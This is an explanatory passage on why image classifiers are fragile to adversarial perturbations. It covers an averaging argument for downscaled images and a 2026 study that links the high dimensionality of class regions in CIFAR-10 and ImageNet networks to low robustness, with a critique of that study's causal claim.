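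The averaging half of Shafahi and colleagues' proof works for any images. Averaging blocks of pixels never increases the typical change per pixel value. A classifier that shrinks a 256-pixel photograph to 64 pixels by averaging, then applies the 64-pixel network, is therefore at least as hard to fool as that network is on small images. The networks trained directly on 256-pixel images were easier to fool, so their extra fragility comes from the networks and their training and is not an unavoidable result of larger images. They are more accurate than the 64-pixel networks, though, and telling image generators apart may depend on fine detail that an attacker can easily disturb.

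Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also attribute the problem to the networks. For each class, they sampled inputs that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence, then estimated how many dimensions the samples fill. The samples filled about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and over 130,000 of 150,528 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Natural images of one class fill only about 10 to 20 dimensions on CIFAR-10, and roughly 20 on ImageNet despite its much larger images. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes were more robust.

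Salvatore and colleagues argue that a class region with so many dimensions passes close to every input. In their simplified model, where class regions are ellipsoids in the CIFAR-10 space, the typical distance from a random point falls from about 22 to about 7 as the region grows to full dimension. But the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in their experiments loses all its accuracy to perturbations of length 1.7 or less, so the model accounts for only part of the closeness. The high dimension may also be a result of the short distance to the boundary rather than its cause. The samples start as random noise, which already varies in all dimensions, and follow the gradient only until the network is confident. When a short path is enough, they keep nearly all the dimensions of the noise.
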